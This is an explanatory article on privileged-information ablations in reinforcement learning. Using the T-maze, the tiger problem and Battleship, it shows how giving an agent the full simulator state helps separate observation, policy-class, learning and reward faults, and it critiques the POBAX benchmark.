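# Privileged-information ablations in reinforcement learning: testing whether a failure lies in what the agent observes

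## What the agent sees, what it is rewarded for, and how it learns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behavior to earn more reward in the future. When the trained agent performs poorly, the cause may lie in the information the agent receives, the reward, or the algorithm, and these failures can look the same. A privileged-information ablation is a test for telling them apart. The experimenter retrains the agent with information it would not have in ordinary use, often the full internal state of the simulator, keeps the rest of the setup unchanged, and checks whether performance recovers.

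### States, observations and beliefs

*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), describes a loop in which the agent receives some indication of the environment's state, chooses an action that changes the state, and receives a reward. The state is everything in the simulator that determines what happens next and what reward follows, including positions, velocities, hidden counters and the location of a goal. The agent is not told which action would have been best. It gets only the reward for the action it took, and the payoff from a good choice may arrive many steps later.

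The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy. Training aims at a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward fifty steps away counts for about 36% of its full amount at γ = 0.98 and almost nothing at γ = 0.5. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state onward. Many algorithms train the policy, also called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates value. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the policy accordingly. Only the policy is needed after training, so the developer can discard the critic.

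A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this mathematically. It consists of the states, the actions, a transition function T (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, a distribution over starting states and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that receives the state itself needs no memory.

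Most agents observe less than the full state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and an observation function Φ(o | s), which gives the probability of receiving observation o in state s. Kaelbling and colleagues call this function the "input function" and assume for most of their survey that it passes the state through unchanged. An environment is partially observable when the current observation does not determine the state.

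The agent can still draw on its history, meaning all observations and actions of the episode so far, and the best policy in a POMDP generally depends on it. A more compact summary is the belief, the probability of each possible state given the history. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the rule for updating a belief b after an action a and a new observation o′:

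b′(s′) ∝ Φ(o′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

To update its belief, the agent applies the transition probabilities to its old belief, multiplies the result by how likely the new observation is in each state, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. An agent that holds the belief can act as well as one that holds the whole history. But computing the belief requires knowledge of T and Φ, which a learning agent normally lacks. Designers therefore often use a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from step to step, and rely on training to fill that memory with something equivalent to the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues found that this happens to a degree. As their networks learned, the memory carried more and more information about the belief over the variables that mattered for the task.

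Partial observability harms an agent through aliasing, in which two situations look the same to the agent but call for different actions or have different values. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gives the example of a robot that can see only forward and may have a battery charger behind it. Whether the robot should back up depends on whether the charger is there, which it can't tell from its current view.

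### The T-maze

*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) uses a small task that isolates the problem. The agent starts at one end of a corridor that leads to a T-junction. A sign in the starting cell shows whether the goal lies up or down. The agent walks to the junction and turns, receiving a reward of 4 for the correct turn or −0.1 for the wrong one. Either turn ends the episode. All the corridor cells look alike, and the junction looks the same wherever the goal is.

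*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a version in which each observation has four binary entries. Two give the sign (up or down) and are 1 only in the starting cell. The third marks the corridor and the fourth the junction. With n corridor cells between the start and the junction, the agent reaches the junction in n + 1 moves. Each move discounts the final reward by another factor of γ, so the optimal return is 4γⁿ⁺¹. For n = 10 and γ = 0.98, the discount factor that Bakker used, this is about 3.20.

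Now take a policy without memory, which looks only at the current observation. At the junction it receives (0, 0, 0, 1) in every episode. It can always turn up, always turn down or toss a coin, and since the goal lies equally often on each side, it will be right half the time whichever it does. The reward at the junction averages (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95, and the return falls to 1.95γⁿ⁺¹, or about 1.56. More training will not help, and neither will a better learning algorithm, as long as the policy has no memory. (Bakker's agent also pays 0.1 for every step on which it stands still. Without that charge there is a loophole: always turn up, but refuse to leave the start when the sign shows "down". That would do very slightly better than guessing.)

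*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) describes the same fault in terms of the model. Treating observations as states produces an MDP in which going up from the junction reaches the goal half the time. In the actual task, going up always reaches the goal after one sign and never does after the other.

Tao and colleagues also provide a "full observation" version, in which the two sign entries keep their values at every step. The observation still has four entries, so the network's shape is unchanged, as are the reward and the learning algorithm. At the junction the agent now receives (1, 0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 0, 1), so a policy without memory can earn the full 4γⁿ⁺¹.

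Memory is the other repair, because the agent's history contains the sign. The belief about the goal is 50–50 before the first observation, certain after it, and unchanged along the corridor, since a corridor cell looks the same in both cases. The hard part is remembering that one bit until the junction. A common method stacks the last m observations into one input. Here m must be at least n + 2 to include the sign, and Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, point out that the complexity of learning general functions of such a window grows exponentially with m. Bakker instead used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network built to hold information over long delays, and tested it on corridors of length 5 to 70, with ten runs at each length. Every run succeeded up to length 50, after which performance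 gradually declined. A simpler recurrent network, and a table-based learner with one memory bit that it could switch on and off, worked only for much shorter delays.

In one variant, from *MATE* (2026), a paper on memory for tasks with a hidden context, the sign stands one step behind the starting position, so the agent has to walk the wrong way first to read it. Even the agent's history doesn't contain the information until the agent reads the sign. Repeating the sign in every observation would remove the need to look as well as the need to remember.

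### Why a low score does not locate the fault

Before learning starts, a designer decides what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what earns reward and when an episode ends. These choices make up the task specification. The learning algorithm is separate and includes the update rule, the network, the exploration method and settings such as the step size. The discount factor is formally part of the MDP, but practitioners often adjust it as a training setting.

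Suppose a trained T-maze agent turns the correct way in half of its episodes. Its policy may have no memory. The designer may have mistakenly given both arms a reward of 4, so that the agent has no reason to heed the sign. Or the agent may have a recurrent network that could remember the sign, but training never taught it to, which is a real risk in the longest corridors. Repeating the sign would help in the first and third cases but not in the second.

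Reward and episode end can also interact in ways that a return curve hides. Suppose the T-maze gives an extra 0.1 reward on every step. With γ = 0.98, an agent that paces the corridor forever collects a return of 5, against roughly 4.3 for walking straight to the goal when n = 10, so the best policy never turns at the junction. This agent earns a high return without reaching the goal, so the experimenter needs to measure the outcome the designer wanted, such as the share of episodes that reach the goal.

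An agent may also fail to learn a correctly specified task. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that, in the worst case, the experience needed to find a near-optimal policy in a POMDP grows exponentially with episode length. That result concerns pathological tasks whose observations carry no useful information, but ordinary choices matter too. Tao and colleagues changed scores by altering the network's width, and also by altering the number of simulator copies running in parallel while keeping the total amount of experience fixed. Programming errors can be just as hard to see. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a couple of months of failed training runs caused by the normalization (rescaling) of rewards and pixel data. Even in hindsight, no obvious clue pointed to normalization,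 and the problem affected both the observations and the reward.

### Where the practice came from

The idea that an agent's inputs can cause its failures is older than deep learning. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) studied an agent that manipulated colored blocks and registered only the few objects it was attending to. Different arrangements of blocks often produced the same internal representation, a problem they called perceptual aliasing.

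In one of Whitehead and Ballard's examples, seven positions numbered 0 to 6 lie in a row, with a goal after the last. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 5000, and the best policy is to move right everywhere. Suppose positions 2 and 5 now look identical to the agent. It can still choose well, since moving right is correct in both. Yet one-step Q-learning, which estimates an action's value from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, cannot keep the best policy. It gives the merged position a value that blends those of a position far from the goal and one near it. Position 4 leads into the merged position, so its estimated value is the blended value discounted once, which is lower. From position 3, moving back to the merged position therefore looks better than moving forward to position 4. When Whitehead and Ballard started the learner on the optimal policy, it moved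 away from it. They write that, in general, such a system oscillates among policies without settling.

They also remarked that a learner with access to the state of the world could learn the task directly, which is the idea behind the later test. In this example, giving the agent the state would fix the failure, even though the agent could act well without it. The failure came from the combination of the observations and the learning rule.

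The same technique later appeared as debugging advice. In August 2017 John Schulman, lead author of the widely used learning algorithm PPO, gave a talk on practical deep reinforcement learning, and williamFalcon (2017) published notes on it in *DeepRLHacks*. According to the notes, someone whose agent has to learn from images might begin with hand-made features. If the network seems to need an object's location, they can supply the x and y coordinates, get that working, and then make the problem harder until the full task is solved. The notes list simplifying the reward as a separate approach, for instance by rewarding closeness to a target instead of only a hit. They also include a check that requires no retraining, which is to look at the agent's observations and see whether a person could control the system from them. Coordinates differ slightly from the sign in the T-maze because the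 image may already contain them. In that case, supplying them saves the network the work of extracting them, which could by itself explain an improvement.

### The test and its four forms

In the simplest version of the test, the experimenter trains an agent on its ordinary observations and measures its performance, then trains a fresh copy with privileged information, which the deployed agent would not have. The reward, actions, rule for ending episodes, algorithm and amount of training stay the same. Both agents should also be tuned with equal effort. Tao and colleagues, for example, ran the same hyperparameter search for the ordinary and full-observation T-maze agents without memory, then trained each 30 times from different random seeds. A clear rise in performance counts as recovery. It can mean that the ordinary agent's history lacked the information, that its kind of policy could not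 use the history, or that training did not find the best policy of that kind.

The privileged information can enter at four places:

- The policy's input, as when the sign stays on throughout the T-maze. The resulting agent serves only for diagnosis if the information will be missing in use.
- The critic's input. The policy keeps its ordinary observations, while the critic knows which arm holds the goal. This arrangement is called asymmetric actor-critic.
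- A teacher. A second policy acts with the full state and always turns the right way, and the agent learns to imitate it from ordinary observations.
- A prediction target. The agent's network has to predict the hidden quantity as an extra training task. In the T-maze it would have to output the sign at every step, which it can do at the junction only if its memory has kept it.

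## What follows when performance recovers

When an agent fails on its ordinary observations and a fresh copy succeeds with the full state, the usual inference is that the observations were to blame, and that the reward and the learning rule are sound. Step by step, it runs:

1. Only the agent's input changed between the two runs.
2. Performance rose.
3. The higher level of performance was attainable from the original observations.
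4. Nothing but the added information explains the rise.
5. So the fault lay in the observations.

A careful experimenter can mostly establish that only the input changed and that performance rose. A longer input usually means a larger network, and training settings that suit one input may suit the other badly. The T-maze that keeps its sign entries switched on avoids the change in size, but few tasks allow this. The rise in performance also has to be larger than the spread between random seeds, and it should appear in the outcome the designer wanted as well as in the return.

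The claim about attainability is easier to overlook because people who make the inference rarely state it. Calling the first agent's score a failure assumes that an agent with the same observations could have scored higher. If none could, the first agent is not at fault, and the rise measures only how much easier the task is for an agent that knows more.

### The full state sets an upper bound

An agent that sees the full state can always do at least as well as one that sees only the history, because it could ignore the extra information and act on the history anyway. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, writes the resulting bound as:

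V*(b) ≤ Σₛ b(s) V_MDP(s)

The left side is the best expected return from belief b. The right side is the best return in the fully observed version of the task, averaged over the states the agent might be in. Planners use this bound because efficient methods exist for the fully observed problem, whereas exact planning in a POMDP is intractable in general. Hauskrecht's test maze had only 20 rooms, six actions and eight observations, yet exact methods could not solve it. An experimenter therefore often knows the upper bound but not what the original agent could have reached.

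The two can differ widely, as the tiger problem shows. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses this problem to illustrate POMDP policies. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent receives 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. In the original, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. To keep the arithmetic short, the version here ends when the agent opens a door and doesn't discount rewards.

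An agent that receives the full state knows where the tiger is. It opens the other door at once and earns 10.

Now take an agent that knows only the last sound it heard. Opening a door before listening earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. Listening once and then opening the door opposite the sound earns

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 − 1 = −7.5

The best this agent can do is −7.5. Listening again doesn't help, because the new sound replaces the old one and is no more reliable. Never opening a door is worse, because the agent loses 1 per step forever.

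An agent with memory can combine the evidence from successive sounds. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each sound from the right divides them by the same factor. Opposite sounds cancel, so only the lead matters, meaning how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. At a lead of k, the odds that the tiger is on the leading side are 5.67ᵏ to 1, and Pₖ is the corresponding probability.

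Each listen moves the lead toward the true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. When the agent stops, the lead is k toward the true side with probability Pₖ and k toward the wrong side otherwise, so the average final lead toward the true side is k(2Pₖ − 1). Dividing this by 0.7 gives the average number of listens, Nₖ. The expected return is then 10 − 110(1 − Pₖ) − Nₖ, since the reward for a wrong door is 110 lower than for a right one.

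| Lead at which the agent opens a door | Chance of the safe door | Average number of listens | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 96.98% | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 99.45% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 99.90% | 5.70 | 4.19 |

Waiting for a lead of three is the best of these rules, and it is also the best policy of any kind. At a lead of three, opening the door is worth 10 − 0.60 = 9.40. One more listen would cost 1, so even if it revealed the tiger's position for certain the agent could collect no more than 9. At a lead of two, opening is worth 6.68 and continuing to listen is worth 7.84, so the agent should continue. (In the original game the best rule is to wait for a lead of only two. Time spent listening there also delays the next prize. A lead of two earns about 1.08 per action in the repeated game, against 0.98 for a lead of three.)

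The agent with the full state earns 10, but no agent that relies on sounds can average more than about 5.2. A designer who aimed for 10 would keep changing networks and learning rules without reaching it.

Hauskrecht describes tighter bounds. One of them, QMDP, assumes that the agent will learn the state after its next action. For the tiger problem it gives 9, because the agent loses 1 by listening and then gains 10. Hauskrecht's own refinement, the fast informed bound, is never looser than QMDP, but it also gives 9 here. Neither is close to 5.16, because both leave out most of the reward the agent loses in finding out where the tiger is.

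Sometimes a better comparison than the full-state agent is available. Tao and colleagues note that the optimum under full observability is often unachievable, and for the game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid, they define an intermediate version with "perfect memory". The ordinary agent observes only whether its last shot hit. The perfect-memory agent observes a grid of all its past hits and misses, and the full-state agent also observes the ships. An agent that learns to remember should be able to match the perfect-memory agent, since everything on that grid comes from the history. In the tiger problem, the equivalent would be to give the agent the current lead, which would let it earn 5.16 with no memory of its own.

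### Three gaps and an identity

The tiger problem has a best return for the full state, another for the history and a third for an agent limited to the last sound. A trained agent may fall short even of the best that its own kind of policy can do. Write

- S* for the best return possible with the full state,
- H* for the best return possible from the history,
- C* for the best return that the agent's own kind of policy can reach from its observations,
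- T_obs for the return that training delivers with the ordinary observations,
- T_state for the return that training delivers with the full state.

The information gap, S* − H*, is the performance that even an ideal agent loses by not knowing the state. The policy-class gap, H* − C*, is the performance lost when a policy cannot make full use of the history, for instance because it has no memory. The learning gap is the difference in performance between the best policy of the agent's kind and the one that training finds. With ordinary observations, it is C* − T_obs.

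For the full-state agent, assume that its kind of policy includes an optimal one. This is a mild assumption when the network is large enough, since the best action in an MDP depends only on the current state. Its learning gap is then S* − T_state. Recovery is the difference between the two trained agents:

recovery = T_state − T_obs

Substituting T_state = S* − (learning gap with full state) and T_obs = C* − (learning gap with observations) gives

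recovery = (S* − C*) + (learning gap with observations − learning gap with full state)

and since S* − C* is the sum of S* − H* and H* − C*,

**recovery = information gap + policy-class gap + (learning gap with observations − learning gap with full state)**

The information gap and the policy-class gap can't be negative, but the difference in brackets can have either sign. If the full-state policies did not include an optimal one, we would also have to subtract their shortfall from the right-hand side.

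In the tiger problem, the information gap is 10 − 5.16 = 4.84. For an agent that knows only the last sound, the policy-class gap is 5.16 − (−7.5) = 12.66. If training finds the best policy of each kind, both learning gaps are zero and the measured recovery is 17.5. Less than a third of that recovery comes from information missing from the history.

But we can't recover this split from 17.5 alone. Suppose a second agent has a recurrent network that could count sounds, but after training it still opens a door after the first one. It also scores −7.5, rising to 10 when it receives the state. Its policy-class gap is zero and its learning gap is 12.66, so it needs better training, whereas the first agent needs memory.

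Supplying the lead as an input would bring both agents to 5.16, which separates the information gap from everything else but does not separate the policy-class gap from the learning gap. To separate those two, the experimenter has to know the best return available to the agent's kind of policy, which usually requires a very small problem. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, used a maze of 11 squares where the agent can sense only the goal, a penalty square, and whether there is a wall to its left or right. They evaluated all 4,096 deterministic memoryless policies, and the best was the one their learner had found, at 0.024 reward per step. When they added the previous observation to the input, the learner reached 0.1124, which was again the best possible, this time among 1,048,576 policies. Adding a second past observation brought no further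 gain. The learning gap was zero both times, so the whole improvement of about 0.09 per step came from closing a policy-class gap.

A policy-class gap can be very large even when the information gap is small. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan construct a task with two states that look the same. Action A is correct in one state and action B in the other. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while a wrong action gives a reward of −1 and leaves it where it is. An agent that observes the full state receives 1 on every step, for a return of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B. If the two starting states are equally likely, its first reward averages zero and every later reward is 1, for a return of 9. The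 best fixed policy without memory chooses A or B with equal probability at every step, and its return is 0. So the information gap is 1 and the policy-class gap is 9. Multiplying the rewards multiplies both gaps, which is how Singh and colleagues show that confusing two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount.

In cases like this, the fault lay in the observations only in a loose sense, because either better observations or one bit of memory would fix the agent.

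### When the observations make learning harder

The bracketed term in the identity is harder to assign to either observation or learning. It compares the same learning rule on two inputs, and when it is positive, the rule comes closer to the best available policy with the full state than with the observations. The extra loss is then a failure of learning caused by the observations.

Liu and colleagues describe an extreme case, a combination lock whose state the agent cannot see. At each step but the last, one action keeps the lock in a good state, and any other puts it in a bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states look the same until the final step, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if the lock is still in the good state and 0 otherwise. The correct sequence never changes, so an agent that has learned it can get that reward without seeing anything. The information gap is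 therefore zero, and so is the policy-class gap, provided the policy can track which step it is on.

The sequence is hard to find without the state. With four actions and eleven steps, the agent must get ten choices right in the same episode before it learns anything, and there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, a little over a million. An agent that sees the state can work through the lock one step at a time. It acts in 19 different states (one at the first step and two at each of the next nine), which makes 76 state-action pairs. A learner that steers every episode toward a pair it hasn't tried needs at most 76 episodes. If both agents get 10,000 episodes, the one without the state has about a 1% chance of finding the sequence. The experimenter will almost certainly see performance recover from 0 to 1, with the whole recovery coming from the bracketed term.

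These observations don't seem to lack anything the agent needs to act well. The learning rule doesn't seem to be at fault either, because locks like this one produce the exponential worst case that Liu and colleagues cite, which no algorithm can avoid.

At other times, changing the learning rule is enough to fix the failure. In an example from Singh and colleagues, two places, X and Y, lead without immediate reward to separate places that look the same. The agent then collects a reward of 2 if it came from X and nothing if it came from Y. Methods that look only one step ahead, such as one-step Q-learning, give X and Y the same value because the next observation is the same after both. An agent choosing between them on these values would be indifferent, although a policy without memory could always choose X. (Whitehead and Ballard's row of seven positions fails for a similar reason.) A Monte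 Carlo method, which averages the full rewards that followed each visit, gives X and Y their correct values. So the experimenter could repair this agent either by supplying the state, which distinguishes the two places that look the same, or by changing the learning rule and leaving the observations alone.

Loch and Singh tested a repair of the second kind. Their learner, Sarsa(λ), keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent observations and actions. A reward can then directly adjust the values of actions taken several steps earlier, so learning depends less on the muddled values in between. One of their tasks was a grid in which the agent sees only the eight squares around it, so many positions look alike. For an agent that knows its position, the shortest routes from all 46 starting squares take a total of 404 steps. Sarsa(λ) found a policy without memory that takes 416, which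 an exhaustive search had found to be the best possible total for such policies.

On this grid, the information gap and the policy-class gap together come to 12 steps over 46 episodes. Suppose the agent used another learning rule and took thousands of steps with the same observations, but only 404 with the full state. Nearly all of that recovery would come from how the rule handled the observations, even though it would look like strong evidence against the observations themselves. A later paper, *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, takes the results of Loch and Singh to suggest that traces are necessary for finding the best memoryless policy. Loch and Singh are more cautious about how far their success extends, because finding that policy is computationally hard in general.

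When the bracketed term is large, the failure therefore can't be cleanly attributed to either the observations or the learning rule, because it comes from the combination of the two. An experimenter can still ask which is easier to change, and the answer differs between the lock and the grid.

### A reward error that the full state hides

The inference also requires that the information alone explains the rise in performance. The added input might instead give away the correct action, for example, or make exploration easier. Even if the information fully explains the rise, this may not show that the reward is sound.

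Performance can recover even when the fault is in the reward. Suppose the designer of the tiger problem means to set the penalty for opening the tiger's door at 100 but types 10. The return from waiting for a lead of k becomes 10 − 20(1 − Pₖ) − Nₖ, which is 6.00 for a lead of one, 6.71 for two and 5.65 for three. The best policy now opens a door at a lead of two. It opens the tiger's door in 3.0% of episodes, against 0.55% under the intended penalty. The designer notices that this happens too often and runs the test. With the full state, the agent never opens the tiger's door, which is the outcome the designer cares about, and its return rises from 6.71 to 10.

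The full state hides the error because it removes the decision the penalty was meant to control. An agent that listens has to weigh the cost of another listen against the risk of opening the wrong door, and the best choice depends on the reward. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman found in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that as they made the tiger less dangerous in the repeated game, the best strategy became to listen only once before choosing, and eventually not to listen at all. An agent that knows where the tiger is has no reason to listen, so it behaves identically whether the penalty is 10, 100 or 1,000, and whatever a listen costs. Its success is therefore no evidence that either number is right.

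Recovery does rule out some reward errors that would also mislead a fully informed agent, such as equal rewards for both arms of the T-maze or a bonus for pacing its corridor. When the intended outcome recovers, the reward is at least good enough to produce the intended behavior in an agent that knows the state. It may still encourage too much or too little risk-taking or information-gathering, which are problems only when the agent doesn't know the state.

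The learning rule's success with the full state shows that the code runs, that rewards reach the learner, and that the rule can solve the fully observed version of the task. It doesn't show that the rule can learn what to remember, because a policy that sees the full state never has to learn that.

### When performance does not recover

The opposite result invites a matching inference:

1. Only the agent's input changed.
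2. Performance did not rise.
3. If the observations had been at fault, the full state would have raised performance.
4. So the fault lies in the reward or the learning rule.

Setting recovery to zero in the identity shows where this can go wrong:

information gap + policy-class gap + learning gap with observations = learning gap with full state

This equation can hold because every term is zero, in which case both agents do as well as the task allows. If their behavior is still not what the designer wanted, the reward is the first thing to suspect, as in the T-maze with equal arms. The designer may also have expected more than the task allows, in which case nothing is at fault.

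The gaps may also be large and cancel each other. Suppose the tiger's position enters the network as one number among hundreds, and the agent never learns to use it. The privileged agent still opens doors after one sound and earns −7.5, as before. Its learning gap of 17.5 cancels an information gap of 4.84 and a policy-class gap of 12.66. The experimenter would correctly conclude that something is wrong with the learning but wrongly rule out a problem with the observations. Repairing the training would raise the privileged agent's return to 10 but leave the ordinary agent's at −7.5.

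According to Tao and colleagues, a small or absent performance gap means either that partial observability is not a major issue in the task or that something else is interfering, such as the way the features encode the state, the learning dynamics or the hyperparameters. They also report continuous-control tasks in which recurrent agents with some of the state masked beat memoryless agents that received all of it. The identity also allows for negative recovery, when the full state harms learning more than the extra information helps.

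The experimenter should also know how well the privileged agent could have done. In a small simulator, the experimenter can compute this score, S*, by solving the fully observed problem, which takes little compute and also supplies the upper bound. An agent that has the tiger's position and earns −7.5 where 10 is available has failed to learn an easy task, so its score doesn't show what the original observations were missing. If it earns 10 and the ordinary agent also earns close to 10, the original observations were nearly sufficient, and the experimenter can examine the reward next.

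## Giving the full state to the acting policy

The most direct form of the test gives the privileged information to the policy itself. Part of any rise in performance may be out of reach for every agent that has to rely on its history, as in the tiger problem. Adding a run with a perfect-memory observation to the ordinary and full-state runs can show how large that part is.

### Three versions of Battleship

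Tao and colleagues' benchmark, POBAX, includes a game of Battleship with four ships that cover 14 squares of a 10 × 10 grid. The agent loses 1 for every shot and receives 100 once it has hit all 14 squares. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is 100 minus the number of shots. The three inputs are the result of the last shot, the grid of all hits and misses (perfect memory), and the same grid with the ships shown (full state).

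With the full state, the best possible agent needs 14 shots and earns 86. An agent that fires at random without repeating a shot needs about 94 on average and earns about 6.

An analysis of the game on the website DataGenetics, based on 100 million simulated games per strategy, gives an idea of where perfect memory falls between these extremes. Its fleet is slightly larger, at 17 squares, so a player that could see the ships would take 17 shots. Random firing takes a median of 97 shots, and a player that uses its earlier shots well takes 42. Before each shot, this player counts how many placements of the remaining ships would cover each square and fires at the square with the highest count.

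The difference between 42 and 17 shots gives an estimate of 25 for the information gap, which is an upper estimate because a better player might need fewer than 42. A player that ignores its history needs 55 more shots, 97 instead of 42. An experimenter who ran only the full-state version would see an improvement of 80 shots, from 97 to 17, and might expect better memory to produce all of it.

Much of the difference in performance between perfect memory and the original observation is a policy-class gap when the network has no memory. When the network is recurrent, the difference is mostly a learning gap, because the network could have learned to store the grid on its own.

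The rules of the task also affect this difference. In POBAX, the agent cannot fire at the same square twice, so even an agent without memory never wastes a shot that way. In the Battleship task from an older benchmark, *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), the agent can repeat a shot and loses reward for it. Forgetting therefore lowers the agent's reward more in POPGym, although the game is otherwise much the same.

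A perfect-memory observation can also be less than perfect. In RockSample, another POBAX task, a rover moves around a grid and tries to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. It can check a rock from a distance, and the reading is correct with probability

½(1 + 2^(−d/d_max))

where d is the distance to the rock and d_max is the largest distance on the grid. The accuracy falls from 100% at the rock to 75% at the far end. The "perfect memory" version keeps only the latest reading of each rock. But if good and bad rocks are equally common, two agreeing readings from the far end make the rover 90% sure, and two conflicting readings leave it at 50%. An agent that sees only the latest reading would be 75% sure in both cases. This is the same loss that the tiger agent suffers when it knows only the last sound. Tao and colleagues trained their RockSample ceiling agent with a recurrent network because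 it scored better, which they put down to improved function approximation. Another possible reason is that a recurrent network can add up the readings that the input leaves out. A running count of the evidence for each rock would be a safer control.

An agent given a complete record may still fail to use it. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, applies a similar control without retraining. In its "Oracle" condition, the assistant receives exactly the memories a task requires, and the benchmark treats the result as an upper bound on memory supply only. A second condition also gives the assistant the right tools and their order. This helps more on tasks that involve using tools or editing files than on questions about what the assistant remembers, so many of the remaining errors come after the assistant has the memories it needs. A trained perfect-memory agent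 in Battleship could need more than 42 shots for a similar reason, and its score alone would then overstate the information gap.

### A benchmark selected for recovery

Tao and colleagues call an environment "memory improvable" if, with other factors roughly equal, agents with more state information outperform agents with less. They argue that a benchmark for memory should contain only such environments, because a better score is then more likely to come from better handling of partial observability.

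Memory improvability depends on the trained agents as well as on the task, and the name is slightly misleading. The tiger problem would count as memory improvable even for an agent that already uses its memory as well as possible, because an agent with the full state still earns more. Tao and colleagues therefore want the ceiling to be a score that an agent with memory could reach, where possible.

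Apart from the T-maze, which serves as a quick check, the benchmark covers these tasks:

| Task | Ordinary observation | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| RockSample, two sizes | Position and the result of the current check | Position and the latest reading of every rock |
| Battleship | Last shot and its result | A computed policy that tracks where the ships may be |
| Walker and HalfCheetah (simulated walking bodies) | Velocities only | Positions and velocities |
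| Two mazes | The six cells in front of the agent | The whole map, centered on the agent |
| Ant and HalfCheetah from images | One 32 × 32 image | The simulator's numerical features |
| Crafter (a survival game) | The screen without the agent's inventory | Observations that include the inventory |

Tao and colleagues ran three learners with memory: a recurrent version of the PPO algorithm, the same version with an added λ-discrepancy training objective, and a transformer. Over 30 random seeds, all three scored above the memoryless agent with the same observations and below the ceiling.

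We would expect that pattern if memory supplied part of the missing information, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the tasks were chosen for having a gap between floor and ceiling. Also, for RockSample, Walker and HalfCheetah, the floor agent has no memory while the ceiling agent has a recurrent network, so the gap includes any advantage of that network as well as the effect of the extra information. One way to check would be to run the recurrent network on ordinary observations and clear its memory at every step.

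The Battleship ceiling has a different problem. Tao and colleagues describe it as the score of an optimal belief policy and cite the DataGenetics analysis, but that analysis doesn't prove that its counting player is optimal. The player is also told when it has sunk a ship, and the POBAX agent is not. If Tao and colleagues kept those announcements in their calculation, the ceiling may be higher than their agents could reach. Allen and colleagues avoid this problem on small problems by using a solver to find the best policy that acts on the belief. They scale scores so that a random policy gets 0 and this policy gets 1.

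Tao and colleagues left a third maze out of the benchmark. Like the other two, it requires the agent to work out where it is, but it was also a hard exploration problem with sparse rewards for all three memory learners. The agent receives a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal, in episodes of up to 6,000 steps. Even in the two smaller mazes, agents needed 256 and 512 copies of the simulator running in parallel to learn effectively. A low score on a task like this may have little to do with memory, because an agent that never reaches the goal has no reward from which to learn what to remember. A map would help an agent that knew it should go to the goal, but the agent also has to discover that it should go there.

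### When less information scores higher

The benchmark's masked continuous-control tasks, which hide either the positions or the velocities of a simulated body, come from a larger set. Across that set, Tao and colleagues found that memoryless agents with the full state usually performed worse than recurrent agents with partial observations, which is the reversal mentioned earlier. This happened, for example, in Ant and Walker with only positions visible.

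The memoryless agents received the hidden velocities directly, while the recurrent agents could at best recover them from successive positions, so the recurrent agents can't have done better because they had more information. The comparison changes both the input and the network, and the change of network mattered more.

Separating the effect of the network from the effect of the input takes four runs, with each network tested on each input. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares agents with and without recurrence in this way, over 10 seeds. All the agents performed competitively with the full state, but recurrence helped much more when observations were incomplete and noisy. This is what one would expect if the recurrent network helps mainly by providing memory.

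Results on a simulated humanoid robot are less clear-cut. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, divided the robot's 348 state variables into positions, velocities, masses and forces, and removed one or two groups at a time. Their agent processes a fixed window of past observations in parallel. They compared it with an LSTM agent and with TD3, a standard algorithm without memory, to which they gave the full state. Each score below is the average over the last quarter of one million training steps, with five seeds.

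| Agent | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Full state | 4,092 |
| Window of past observations | No forces | 5,017 |
| Window of past observations | No masses or forces | 4,537 |
| Window of past observations | No velocities | 3,658 |
| LSTM | No forces | 1,041 |

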